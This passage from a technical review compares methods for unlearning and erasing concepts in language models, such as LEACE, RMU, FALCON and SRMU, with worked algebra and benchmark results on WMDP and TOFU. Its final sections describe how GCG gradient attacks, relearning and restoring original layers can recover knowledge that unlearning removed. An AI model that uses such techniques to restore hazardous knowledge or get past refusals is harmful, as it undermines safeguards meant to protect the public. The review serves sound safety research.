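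Another of their experiments tests precision more directly. They merged the whole forget set into a single vector and applied it to every question without checking the question's topic. Utility fell from 0.60 to zero on the smallest model. On the three-billion-weight model it stayed just above 0.5, though the overall balance of forgetting and utility got worse. Their full system is therefore selective largely because it filters questions, and the direction alone does not separate forgotten authors from retained ones. DOGE has no such filter after training. It relies on a different mechanism, in which the weights themselves would have to learn the distinction, and the retain ROUGE of 52.9 suggests that they learned it badly.

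Other work has changed what gets subtracted. *RA²* (2026) argues that gradient ascent, which DOGE relies on, moves forgotten activations wherever the loss rises, and that a retain loss can protect the retained examples without giving the forgotten ones a sensible target. LUNAR, whose formula is given in *TULIP* (2026), sets a target. It subtracts the forget average from the average over prompts that the model already declines to answer, such as questions about things that do not exist, and trains the forget activations to shift by that vector. *Nullify* (2026) uses the same questions in both averages, because forget questions look like retained ones on the surface. It pairs each forget question once with the memorised answer and once with an admission of ignorance, and averages the activations over each version. The names, topics and wording of the questions then cancel in the subtraction.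 The difference between a specific answer and "I don't know" remains, so the direction may have as much to do with declining to answer as with the facts.

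## Linear concept erasure and what it guarantees

Researchers were deleting directions from activations for years before DOGE, using a method called concept erasure. It tries to remove one labelled property, such as a person's gender or a word's part of speech, and leave everything else in place. They have used it for fairness (a hiring model should not use an applicant's gender) and interpretability (if a model performs worse after a property is removed, it was probably using that property). Unlike DOGE, concept erasure also offers a proof of what the deletion removes.

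### One classifier after another

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced iterative null-space projection (INLP) in *Null It Out*. They train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations, project out the direction the classifier uses, and train a new classifier on what remains. They repeat this until no new classifier beats always guessing the most common label, and call the resulting activations linearly guarded. For a property with two values, each round removes one dimension.

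"Null It Out" tested INLP on GloVe, an older set of vectors for English words, using the 7,500 most male and 7,500 most female words as ranked along the direction between "he" and "she". A linear classifier told the two groups apart with 100% accuracy before the edit and 49.3% after 35 rounds. Ten rounds brought accuracy down to 54.4%, whereas removing ten hand-picked differences, such as "woman" minus "man", left it at 80.7%.

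INLP needs many rounds because projecting out a classifier's direction usually leaves the class averages different. *LEACE* (Belrose and colleagues, 2023) gives a four-point example. Class A has the activations (1, 2) and (−1, 0), and class B has (1, 0) and (−1, −2). The difference x₂ − x₁ is 1 throughout class A and −1 throughout class B, so a classifier separates them perfectly along (−1, 1). Projecting out that direction moves class A to (1.5, 1.5) and (−0.5, −0.5), and class B to (0.5, 0.5) and (−1.5, −1.5). The averages still differ, and a new classifier can get three of the four points right. A second round removes the remaining direction, (1, 1), and moves all four points to the origin.

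The original averages are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so they differ only along the second axis. Projecting out that axis makes them equal in one step and keeps the first coordinate. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, similarly found that projecting out the mean difference once from real word vectors removed gender information about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the rest of the space less, although INLP did better on a test of stereotyped associations.

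### The theorem

Belrose and colleagues proved why one projection can be enough. No linear predictor b + Wx can achieve a lower average loss than the best constant prediction exactly when every class has the same average activation. This holds for every loss that is convex in the prediction, including cross-entropy and squared error. (With a convex loss, the loss of an average prediction is never higher than the average of the losses.)

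Suppose first that every class has the same average activation. Because the loss is convex, a predictor's average loss over a class is at least the loss of its average prediction for that class. If the predictor is linear, that average prediction is its prediction for the average activation, which is the same for every class. So always predicting this constant does at least as well as using the linear predictor.

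For the converse, suppose that a constant is optimal for cross-entropy and that there are two classes, labelled z = 0 and z = 1, with averages μ₀ and μ₁. If class 1 makes up a share p of the data, the best constant is to predict it with probability p. The gradient for the weights is again the output error times the input, averaged over the data:

E[(p − z)x] = p(1 − p)(μ₀ − μ₁)

At an optimum the gradient is zero, so the averages μ₁ and μ₀ must be equal. If they differed, a small step of the weights along μ₁ − μ₀ would lower the loss.

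The theorem doesn't cover differences between classes other than differences in their averages. For example, suppose a single coordinate takes the values −1 and 1 in class A and −3 and 3 in class B. Both averages are zero, so logistic regression (a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy) learns a weight of zero and predicts 50% for every point, with a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. A quadratic probe can use x², which is 1 in class A and 9 in class B. The score x² − 5 classifies every point correctly, with a loss of about 0.02.

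Accuracy is not a convex loss, so the theorem doesn't cover it either. In this example, the rule "x > 2 means class B" classifies three of the four points correctly. Logistic regression doesn't produce this rule, because the score x − 2 is −5 at the misclassified point x = −3, and the large loss there raises the average loss to 1.42.

### Why LEACE whitens the activations

A linear edit x → Px + b makes the two averages equal if and only if P sends their difference to zero. Many edits do this, including one that deletes all the information in the activations. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the activations least, measured by mean squared distance.

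In the four-point example, plain projection replaces the second coordinate with zero, and the average squared change is 2. But the second coordinate is the sum of the first coordinate and the label (1 for A, −1 for B), so plain projection discards more than the label. LEACE subtracts only the label from the second coordinate, which turns (x₁, x₂) into (x₁, x₁), and the average squared change is 1.

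To separate the two parts, LEACE whitens the activations first. It subtracts the overall mean m and multiplies by W = Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the covariance matrix. Every direction then has a variance of one, and no two directions at right angles are correlated. LEACE projects out the whitened difference of averages and then reverses the whitening. For two classes whose averages differ by d, the two edits are, up to a constant shift:

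Plain projection: x − d · dᵀ(x − m) / (dᵀd)

LEACE: x − d · dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − m) / (dᵀΣ⁻¹d)

Plain projection and LEACE both subtract a multiple of d, but they measure the multiple differently. Plain projection measures the activation along d, so the measurement includes everything correlated with that component. LEACE measures it along Σ⁻¹d, the direction of the best least-squares classifier. In the example, this is (−1, 1), the direction that INLP deleted, but LEACE subtracts along (0, 1). DOGE uses the same direction u for measuring and subtracting, so even a correct difference of averages can remove or amplify unrelated information.

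For a property with k values, LEACE removes at most k − 1 dimensions. Unlike plain projection, it can lengthen activations. At certain layers of some models, the activations grew without limit, so Belrose and colleagues blended in some plain projection to prevent this.

### What LEACE did to language models

In their first experiment, Belrose and colleagues erased gender from the final-layer vectors that BERT, an early transformer, produced for short biographies. They used a classifier to predict each person's profession from the vectors. After LEACE had removed one dimension, logistic regression could predict gender only at chance level, while accuracy on professions fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between the rates at which the classifier recognised women's and men's professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084.

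Retraining the profession classifier on the edited vectors raised accuracy to 78.1% but brought the gap back to 0.158, even though no linear classifier could learn gender from those vectors. This is probably because the gap compares men and women within each profession, while LEACE equalises their average vectors only over the whole dataset. Ravfogel and colleagues had foreseen the problem and trained each INLP classifier on people from a single profession. On the same task, their edit used 300 classifiers and, with a retrained profession classifier, reduced the gap from 0.184 to 0.095 and accuracy from 80.9% to 75.2%.

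A second experiment tested where BERT uses part-of-speech information by erasing it from one layer at a time. To erase 18 tags, LEACE removed 17 of BERT's 768 dimensions, while INLP removed 360 and still left the tags partly predictable. The two methods disagreed about where the information matters most, since LEACE did the most damage at layer 11 and INLP at layer 6. INLP's result is hard to trust because it deletes so much other information.

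In their largest experiment, Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of LLaMA and Pythia, two families of language models. They fitted the edits on about four million tokens and measured prediction loss, in bits per byte of text (lower is better), on another four million. They compared LEACE with SAL (spectral attribute removal), which gives the same linear guarantee by plain projection, and with deleting the same number of random dimensions.

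| | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-30B | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Random dimensions | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 2.25 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.44 | 4.69 |
| Token frequencies only | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

Belrose and colleagues conclude that these models rely heavily on linearly encoded parts of speech. The random control supports this only weakly, because random directions hold little of the activation. SAL is a more informative comparison. On LLaMA-7B, it added 2.55 bits to the loss and LEACE added 1.04, though both targeted the same concept, so most of SAL's damage came from losing something else. LEACE's own figure may also include such damage, because the edited Pythia-12B predicts text worse than a table of token frequencies does and has probably lost more than grammar.

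### Fresh data and nonlinear readers

The guarantee is exact only for the data used to fit the edit. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) compared results on fitting data and new data using CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no attributes. They tested 85 pairs of attributes, one to erase and one to keep, on four image encoders. They scored each probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. After LEACE, a linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the fitting data and between 0.538 and 0.554 on photographs of new people. A small neural network scored between 0.863 and 0.903 on those new photographs.

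So LEACE removed nearly all the linear information but left much that a nonlinear classifier could recover. INLP has the same weakness. A network with one hidden layer still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy from GloVe vectors that INLP had edited. A support vector machine with a radial kernel, which is also nonlinear, did no better than chance on those vectors, so the failure of one nonlinear probe is weak evidence that the information is gone.

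This limits what the theorem can offer unlearning, since the rest of a language model is itself nonlinear. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, from the research group EleutherAI, goes further and derives a formula that removes all quadratic information about a concept. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) applies LEACE, removes the leading differences in covariance, and then trains a small network to detect the concept and repeatedly moves the activations against its gradient. It retrains the network every eight rounds because a new one can detect what the last one missed. The paper reports better results than earlier nonlinear methods, but gives no guarantee against other networks. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no edit can stop every nonlinear model from recovering a concept without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

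EleutherAI warns in *Free Form LEACE* that edits that use each example's label can add nonlinear information. Suppose class A has the values 0 and 1, and class B has 0, 1 and 1. Subtracting each class's own average gives −0.5 and 0.5 in class A, but −0.67 and 0.33 in class B. The averages are now equal, but each value occurs in only one class, whereas before both classes contained 0 and 1.

### When the concept overlaps with what should stay

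He and colleagues also prove that erasure conflicts with usefulness when the erased property is correlated with a retained one. In their example of 19,237 chest X-rays, the task is to detect a collapsed lung, and the property to erase is the presence of a chest tube, which is used to treat the condition. About 88% of the images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. Any good linear score for collapsed lungs is therefore higher on average for images with tubes, but LEACE removes this difference.

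After LEACE, a linear probe's AUROC for collapsed lungs fell from 0.907 to 0.731. Among patients with the same diagnosis, an attacker could still detect whether a patient had a tube with an AUROC of 0.771, down from 0.870. He and colleagues then removed only the differences between patients with and without tubes within each diagnosis. The AUROC for collapsed lungs recovered to 0.865, while the attacker's AUROC was 0.767, almost the same as with ordinary LEACE. Ordinary LEACE had therefore done more damage to the detection of collapsed lungs while adding practically no protection within diagnoses.

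The same conflict arises when the forget set contains virology papers and the retain set contains Wikipedia articles, because equalising their averages also removes the difference in genre, which the model needs for other subjects. Using a matched retain set of harmless papers would correspond to comparing patients with the same diagnosis. Such a comparison needs labels for both properties and enough examples of every combination. In the X-ray collection, each test fold had only about 34 images that showed a tube but no collapsed lung, so the correction for that group was noisy.

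### Later layers can rebuild the concept

A nonlinear layer can turn a difference in spread back into a difference in averages. In the example with class A at ±1 and class B at ±3, a linear probe learns nothing. Suppose the next layer computes |x|, which takes two ordinary neurons. Its output is 1 for class A and 3 for class B, so a linear probe can tell the classes apart.

Erasing a concept at one layer guarantees little about what the model can do in later layers, so Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information layer by layer. They fitted an edit at the first layer, ran the edited activations through to the next, and fitted a new edit there. Fitting all the edits on the original model and switching them on together may leave the concept in place, because each edit changes the activations that later edits receive.

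### From an attribute to a body of facts

Concept erasure needs a label for every activation and removes what predicts that label. If the labels are "forget" and "retain", LEACE makes the averages of the two sets equal by moving every activation along the same vector d. The difference between the activations for two forgotten TOFU authors changes only along d, so the model could still tell them apart and recall where each was born. One label per author would remove more, but the answers would still be in the weights. Belrose and colleagues call for tests on concepts much narrower than parts of speech.

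Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Representation Unlearning*, drop the attribute and try to remove whole classes or individual training examples from image classifiers. They leave the network unchanged and train a small map f on the activations z just before its final layer. Their aim is to preserve information about retained images while limiting information about forgotten ones. Measuring this information directly is intractable, so they assume Gaussian noise around each activation, which reduces both goals to squared distances:

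L_retain = ½ · average of ‖z − f(z)‖² over retained images

L_forget = ½ · average of ‖z′ − f(z)‖² over forgotten images z and images z′ from the whole dataset

Training minimises L_retain + βL_forget, with β = 0.001. The loss is meant to keep retained activations where they are and move forgotten ones to the average of the whole dataset, the point with the smallest mean squared distance to all z′. It moves every forgotten activation toward that average, whereas LEACE moves only the class average. When no retained images are available, the final layer's weight vector for each class replaces that class's average activation.

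They removed one of the 10 classes in CIFAR-10, five of the 100 in CIFAR-100 and ten of the 200 in Tiny ImageNet, which are standard image datasets. The table gives test accuracy (%) on retained and forgotten classes, averaged over five runs. SCRUB, one of the stronger competing methods, trains the weights using the original model as a teacher.

| | CIFAR-10 retained / forgotten | CIFAR-100 retained / forgotten | Tiny ImageNet retained / forgotten |
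|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 93.1 / 94.4 | 73.8 / 71.2 | 59.7 / 64.9 |
| Retrained | 94.1 / 0.0 | 74.4 / 1.1 | 59.7 / 0.0 |
| SCRUB | 93.1 / 0.0 | 73.3 / 9.9 | 48.9 / 0.0 |
| Representation Unlearning | 93.5 / 1.9 | 73.4 / 0.2 | 58.7 / 0.6 |
| Same, without retained images | 93.2 / 4.0 | 69.3 / 0.2 | 51.6 / 0.5 |

On Tiny ImageNet, the method was 233 times faster than retraining, and 757 times faster when it used no retained images. These are strong results for forgetting whole classes. Almudévar and Ortega also claim that their method's predictions were the closest to the retrained model's, but SCRUB's were closer on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They did not use LEACE as a baseline.

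The losses suggest that the map mainly suppresses coordinates that are much less active on retained data than on forgotten data. Suppose the map can only rescale one coordinate by a factor a, and that coordinate averages zero on both sets. If its average square is r on retained data and s on forgotten data, the best factor is a = r / (r + βs). With β = 0.001 and r equal to s, a is 0.999 and the coordinate barely changes. If r is only a ten-thousandth of s, a is 0.09. The final layers of an image classifier often have such coordinates for each class, so the method should work there.

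Forgetting worked less well for a random tenth of the training images, which has no coordinates of its own. Almudévar and Ortega tested this with a membership inference attack. On CIFAR-10, the attack's accuracy was 58.0% before unlearning and 57.7% afterwards, compared with 54.2% for a retrained model. On CIFAR-100, it rose slightly from 70.5% to 70.9%, compared with 68.7% after retraining. It fell clearly only on Tiny ImageNet, from 79.2% to 75.6%, compared with 73.0% after retraining. The map did bring the model's predictions closer to the retrained model's on all three datasets.

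Even for whole classes, the map only shrinks a coordinate to 9% of its value, whereas LEACE's projection would delete it. A new classifier could multiply the coordinate by about 11 to recover the original value. The assumed Gaussian noise would hide some of this information, but only if the system added it to the activations. Almudévar and Ortega acknowledge that the network before the map still encodes the forgotten images, which is a more basic limit. Their method protects against people who see only the model's outputs, but anyone with the weights can remove the map. They suggest closing this gap by training the whole network with the same losses, which would take much more computation, and leave language models to future work.

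## Pushing activations towards a random or a chosen vector

Representation misdirection moves the activations for forgotten data to values that ordinary text never produces, whereas Representation Unlearning moves them to the dataset average. Li and colleagues introduced representation misdirection alongside WMDP, and later methods often use it as a baseline. Their first version, contrastive unlearn tuning, derived the target vector from the hazardous topic. Their final version, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), uses a random vector. Deriving the target from data is unnecessary if a random one works as well.

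### The random target

Li and colleagues draw a vector whose entries lie between 0 and 1, scale it to length one, and keep this vector u fixed throughout training. At one chosen layer, h(t) is the activation that the model in training computes for token t, and h₀(t) is the original model's activation. The loss has two parts:

L_forget = average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over the tokens of the forget set

L_retain = average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over the tokens of the retain set

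Training minimises L_forget + α · L_retain and changes only the weights of the chosen layer and the two before it. The number c sets the length of the target, and α sets how strongly the loss penalises changes to retained activations. Suppose c·u is (6, 8) and a forget activation is (1, 3). Its squared distance from the target is 50. If a retained activation drifts by (0.1, 0.1), its squared distance from its original value is only 0.02, but with α = 1,200, a common setting, this adds 24 to the loss. Li and colleagues think the method works largely because of the target's length, since in their experiments later layers had trouble processing activations that had grown long at an early layer.

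In RMU, only the target for the forgotten activations is random. For a linear layer with input a, one training step on L_forget changes the weights by a multiple of (c·u − h)aᵀ. When c is large, this is close to a multiple of uaᵀ, a rank-one change with u on the output side and a forget activation on the input side. The input side determines which texts the edit affects, and L_retain corrects the weights where retained inputs overlap with it. RMU therefore contrasts the forget and retain sets during training.

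RMU's random vectors also point in similar directions, because all their entries are positive. Any two of them have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, and each has a similarity of about 0.87 with the all-ones vector. Without this restriction, two random vectors would be almost at right angles.

Li and colleagues tested RMU on three models, with Wikitext as the retain set. Each cell in the table shows the score before and after RMU. MT-Bench measures conversation quality, and the other columns give accuracy in percent.

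| | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 7.65 → 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 8.30 → 8.17 |

None of the three older methods they tried on Zephyr-7B came close. SCRUB lowered the biology score the most, but only to 43.8%, and it also lowered the MMLU score by seven points.

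### Why a random target works

Dang, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, try to explain these results. They assume that training succeeds, so every token of a forget text ends up at c·u + ε, where ε is a small random error. Let g stand for all the later layers and W for the matrix that turns the final activation into logits, the raw scores of the possible next tokens. To first order, the logits are then

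W·g(c·u) + W·J·ε

where J describes how g responds to small changes around c·u. The first term is the same for every forget text, and only ε separates one question from another. The model therefore has almost nothing to base its answer on, which would explain accuracy near 25% on four-option questions.

Dang and colleagues also suggest that a larger c makes the logits more random, because the variance of c·u grows with c². But that variance is over different draws of u, and each model uses a single draw, so a larger c doesn't necessarily make the outputs of any one model vary more.

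Their measurements fit the simpler account better. They had Zephyr-7B generate 30 tokens for each of 3,260 WMDP questions, before and after RMU, and recorded the largest logit at each step. After RMU, the values were lower and more tightly clustered. We would expect the tight clustering if the later layers receive nearly the same input every time. The lower values are weaker evidence of low confidence, because probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Logits of (2, 0) and (12, 10) both give the first token a probability of 88%.

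As Dang and colleagues raised the coefficient c from 1 to 10, the activations on the forget data aligned more closely with u, until most had a cosine similarity near one. WMDP accuracy fell faster, but MMLU accuracy also fell.

The right value of c depends on the layer. With c = 6.5, RMU worked at layers 3 to 10 of Zephyr-7B and failed at layers 11 to 31. Forget activations in the early layers are shorter than 6.5 and grow towards that length during training. In the later layers they are already longer, and training hardly changes their length, so the forget loss does not converge. Adaptive RMU replaces c with β‖h₀‖, where ‖h₀‖ is the original length of the forget activation and β is 5, so the target is longer than the original activation at every layer.

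Averaged over layers 11 to 31, Adaptive RMU lowered accuracy by 15.6 points more than RMU on biology and 9.6 points more on cybersecurity. At layer 7, where ordinary RMU already works, switching to Adaptive RMU lowered accuracy from 28.8% to 23.7% on biology and from 28.8% to 26.5% on cybersecurity, but also from 56.8% to 55.0% on MMLU. A larger c in ordinary RMU would also have lowered all three scores, so the result at layer 7 may reflect only a stronger push. The clearer benefit is not having to search for a new c at every layer, although β still needs tuning.

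### FALCON's targets

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *FALCON*, use the data to help choose both the layer and the target. They pick the layer where the forget and retain activations have the least mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. To estimate it, they reduce the activations to the principal components that account for 95% of the variance and fit a smooth density to them.

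This measure is hard to interpret. Mutual information needs pairs of observations, such as the height and weight of the same person, but there is no natural way to pair virology papers with Wikipedia articles. With random pairs, the true value is zero at every layer, and any differences come from the estimation. Still, the chosen layers had a useful property. In Mistral-7B, the gradients of the forget and retain losses were close to perpendicular at the layer with the lowest estimate, while they often opposed each other at the layer with the highest. For RMU, the same method selected layer 7, which Li and colleagues had already found by trial and error, so the choice of layer alone can't explain an advantage over RMU.

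To build a target, Hu and colleagues start from a random vector r. They find the K leading directions v₁, …, v_K of the activations by SVD and subtract r's components along them:

target ∝ r − w · Σ vᵢ(vᵢᵀr)

With w = 1, the target is perpendicular to all K directions. The method also allows a further transformation and added noise. It uses the directions in which activations vary most, without subtracting anything that the retain set shares. This changes r very little, because removing any ten of 4,096 directions from a random vector leaves a cosine similarity of 0.999 to the original. The change could be larger if r has only positive entries, as in RMU.

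The contrastive part of FALCON is its loss. For a forget text, let S⁺ be the cosine similarity between its current activation and the target, and S⁻ its similarity to an activation from the original model. With one such activation, the loss is

−log [exp(S⁺/τ) / (exp(S⁺/τ) + exp(S⁻/τ))]

where τ = 0.7. At the start, S⁻ is 1 and S⁺ is close to 0, which gives a loss of 1.64. If the activation reaches the target and becomes perpendicular to its old value, the loss falls to 0.21. The retain loss is one minus the cosine similarity between old and new activations. When the gradients of the two losses oppose each other, FALCON projects the retain gradient out of the forget gradient.

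FALCON lowered Yi-6B-Chat's accuracy on WMDP biology from 65.4% to 27.7% and on WMDP cybersecurity from 42.6% to 25.3%, with MMLU accuracy at 60.3%. RMU lowered biology to 50.8% and cybersecurity to 33.5%, with MMLU at 59.6%. Hu and colleagues then replaced one component of FALCON at a time.

| | WMDP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON | 27.5 | 60.3 |
| Random vectors as targets | 27.6 | 57.6 |
| No gradient projection | 27.4 | 58.4 |
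| Squared distance instead of the contrastive loss | 50.7 | 61.4 |

Random targets removed the hazardous knowledge as well as chosen ones did, but MMLU was 2.7 points lower, several times the sampling error of about 0.4. It is odd that such a small change to a vector would matter this much. Differences between training runs could explain the drop, and Hu and colleagues report only one result per variant.

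Squared distance may have failed because the target was too short, rather than because unlearning needs the contrastive loss, as FALCON concludes. FALCON's target has length one, whereas it used c = 40 for RMU on the same model. If the test of squared distance kept the short target, Dang and colleagues' analysis predicts that it would fail.

FALCON also lowers accuracy in neighbouring subjects, so its target vector doesn't separate hazardous knowledge from ordinary knowledge of the same fields. On Yi-6B-Chat, accuracy fell from 72% to 23% in computer security, from 47% to 31% in virology, and from 78% to 68% in high-school biology, while overall MMLU accuracy fell by only 1.6 points.

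### SRMU's importance map

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning*, keep RMU's squared distances but let the data determine how far each coordinate moves. Their method, SRMU, uses the target

T = c · V ⊙ I

where ⊙ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. Each entry of V is 1 or −1, and I is an importance map with values up to 1. Chen and colleagues call V a directional vector that gives semantic control, but they draw its signs at random, so only I depends on the data. In their best version, I is log(1 + v_f/v_r) divided by its largest value, where v_f and v_r are a coordinate's average activations on forget and retain data.

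Suppose three coordinates have forget averages of 10, 1 and 0 and retain averages of 1. The logarithms are 2.40, 0.69 and 0, so the map is (1, 0.29, 0). With c = 20 and V = (1, −1, 1), the target is (20, −5.8, 0). The second coordinate is equally active on both sets, but the forget loss still pushes it towards −5.8. The third is active only on retained data, but the forget loss still penalises any nonzero value because its target is zero. In practice, averages can also be negative, and the logarithm is undefined when the ratio is below −1. Chen and colleagues do not discuss this case.

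Chen and colleagues tried two other maps. One used the difference between the averages, much as DOGE does, and set negative values to zero. The other used the product of the averages, which is large where both sets are active. The difference performed worst of the three maps, though it should have beaten the product if the contrast between the sets mattered most. Chen and colleagues attribute its poor performance to selecting too few coordinates.

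Their other ablations used Zephyr-7B with Wikitext as the retain set.

| | WMDP average | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.0 | 56.9 |
| SRMU | 27.2 | 57.1 |
| V with random entries between 0 and 1 | 27.6 | 56.7 |
| V with every entry 1 | 24.3 | 28.8 |
| V with every entry −1 | 25.6 | 24.8 |
| No importance map | 25.0 | 51.7 |
| Target of zero | 53.9 | 58.4 |

Replacing V with the kind of vector RMU uses made almost no difference. Removing the map lowered MMLU by more than five points, but it also lengthened the target, since the map only shrinks coordinates. Chen and colleagues would have needed to retune c to separate the effect of the map from that of the target's length. Setting the target to zero removed almost no knowledge, which fits Li and colleagues' view that activations need to grow, though the pull towards zero may have been too weak against the retain loss.

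SRMU's best result comes from a harder setting, where the retain set covers the same field as the forget set. In biology, 20.8% of single words and 5.5% of two-word sequences overlapped. Chen and colleagues searched the same range of target sizes for each method.

| | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 64.7 | 44.8 | 58.5 |
| RMU | 48.5 | 41.1 | 51.9 |
| Adaptive RMU | 49.3 | 37.7 | 51.2 |
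| SRMU | 38.3 | 37.1 | 52.5 |

SRMU's ten-point lead in biology is too large to be sampling error, and tuning the target size is unlikely to explain it. The lead does not show that the map identifies the right coordinates, because Chen and colleagues ran all their ablations in the easier setting. Shuffling the map's values among the coordinates would test this, since it would keep the target's length but break its link to the data. After SRMU, the model still scores well above chance on both subjects and loses six points on MMLU, so SRMU handles overlap better than RMU but still not well.

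### Whether the chosen target wins

Four groups ran RMU on Zephyr-7B with Wikitext, which gives a rough idea of how much tuning matters.

| | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, original results | 31.2 | 28.2 | 57.1 |
| RMU, rerun for Adaptive RMU | 28.8 | 28.8 | 56.8 |
| RMU, rerun for FALCON | 34.5 | 28.9 | 57.4 |
| RMU, rerun for SRMU | 28.8 | 28.0 | 56.9 |
| FALCON | 26.7 | 25.3 | 57.4 |
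| SRMU | 28.5 | 25.8 | 57.1 |

RMU's biology score varies by 5.7 points between groups. FALCON beats the RMU run in its own comparison by 7.8 points, but it beats the two strongest RMU runs by only 2.1 and scores about half a point higher on MMLU. SRMU leads RMU by an average of 1.2 points in its main results and 1.8 in its ablations, because the RMU average changes from 28.4% to 29.0%. On Mistral-7B, FALCON leads by 3.1 points in biology and 1.2 in cybersecurity. Tuning could explain most of these differences.

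The choice of target vector probably doesn't explain FALCON's 23-point lead in biology on Yi-6B-Chat, because forgetting stayed the same when Hu and colleagues switched to random targets. FALCON also differs from RMU in its loss, its optimiser and its treatment of conflicting gradients, so the lead probably comes from something else in the method.

Other comparisons also show little benefit from choosing the target vector. In *Beyond Forgetting*, a random vector worked slightly better than one from a truthfulness probe, and DOGE was effectively tied with RMU on WMDP's cyber questions. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* reports lower WMDP scores than RMU on both Phi-1.5B and Zephyr-7B, with slightly higher MMLU, but its method projects the edit into a null space rather than choosing a better target. This pattern is consistent with the algebra of RMU, where the target affects the output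 side of the edit and precision depends mostly on the input side. SRMU's result with similar retain texts is the main evidence that the target can matter.

### Pushing away from the retained data

Tang and Khanna (2026), in *From Logits to Latents*, do without a fixed target. Their regulariser, CLReg, adds a term to an existing unlearning loss. They average the last layer's activations over a text and scale the result to length one. Let z be the vector for a forget text, z⁺ the vector for a paraphrase of it, and r the vector for a retained text. The added term is

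−2τ · log σ((zᵀz⁺ − zᵀr)/τ)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The term falls as the forget text moves closer to its own paraphrase and away from the retained text. Tang and Khanna prove that a small gradient step on z reduces its similarity to r. Their proof holds z⁺ and r fixed, though in training all three depend on the same weights.

Tang and Khanna added CLReg to five methods on TOFU, using Llama models with three and eight billion weights. Model utility rose in all ten cases and forget quality in seven. With gradient difference on the smaller model, forget quality rose from 8 × 10⁻¹² to 0.52, so the test could no longer distinguish the model from a retrained one. On the larger model, the same combination lowered it from 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 1 × 10⁻¹⁰. They tuned each base method first and then searched over CLReg's own settings, so the combined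 versions had more tuning attempts. Their main experiments don't include RMU, so they don't show whether pushing away from retained data beats pushing towards a random vector.

Some of the apparent gains come from forgetting too much. With SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO, CLReg lowered the larger model's forget ROUGE from 0.40 to 0.11, whereas Wen and colleagues' retrained version of a Llama model of this size scored 0.39. The PrivLeak score moved from −49 to 55, and positive values indicate too much forgetting. On news articles from MUSE, another unlearning benchmark, adding CLReg to gradient difference moved PrivLeak from −88 to almost 100. Tang and Khanna's overall forget score can't be used to detect this problem because it stays the same once a model has forgotten more than the retrained one.

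CLReg separates the two sets. Tang and Khanna measure entanglement as the spread within the sets divided by the squared distances of their averages from the overall average. With SimNPO on the larger model, entanglement fell from 20.2 to 5.9. Because the training term directly rewards separation, this drop confirms that training worked, but the separated knowledge may still be in the model. A retrained model would presumably treat the forgotten authors much like any other unfamiliar authors, whereas CLReg gives them their own region. Tang and Khanna suggest that later methods could clip these outlying features to complete the removal.

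### Suppression or erasure

Li and colleagues concede that RMU may also obscure knowledge more than it removes it, because it edits only three layers. When RMU targets layer 7 of Zephyr-7B, all but three of the model's layers keep their original weights and any facts stored in them. Someone with the original model could undo the unlearning by restoring those three layers.

*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes a variant whose target is the original activation plus a random vector. If that vector is the same for every text and training reaches the target exactly, subtracting it at one layer fully undoes the unlearning. RMU is harder to reverse at its target layer because it maps different activations to the same point, which removes the differences between them.

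Li and colleagues answer the objection with two tests. They trained linear probes at every layer to pick the right answer to WMDP questions, using half the questions for training and half for testing, and the probes did only slightly better than chance. But probes after the edited layers read activations that RMU has made nearly identical, and probes before those layers read exactly what the original model computes. We can't tell from either result whether the later weights still store the facts but no longer receive the input that would retrieve them.

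The other test used GCG, an attack that uses gradients to find a string of tokens that makes a model answer a forbidden question. On two questions, GCG got past the original Yi-34B's refusals in fewer than 50 steps, while the RMU version still produced gibberish after 2,500. Dang and colleagues explain that if the activation at the target layer is c·u whatever the prompt contains, changing a token barely changes the attack's loss, so GCG can't use the gradient to choose better tokens. This makes the model harder to attack with gradients, but it would happen even if the later layers still held all the knowledge.

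Hu and colleagues make the stronger claim that FALCON fundamentally alters the model's internal representations. When they attacked Yi-6B-Chat with an enhanced form of GCG for up to 2,000 steps, biology accuracy rose from 27.7% to at most 28.9%. They also recovered little with the logit lens, which applies the output matrix directly to intermediate activations. These tests cover more questions than Li and colleagues' attack but share its weakness, because FALCON also replaces the activations that both techniques depend on. A relearning test can bring dormant weights back into use, and Sondej and colleagues' test did so for much of the knowledge that standard methods had removed.

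## Projecting out forgotten data and protecting retained data

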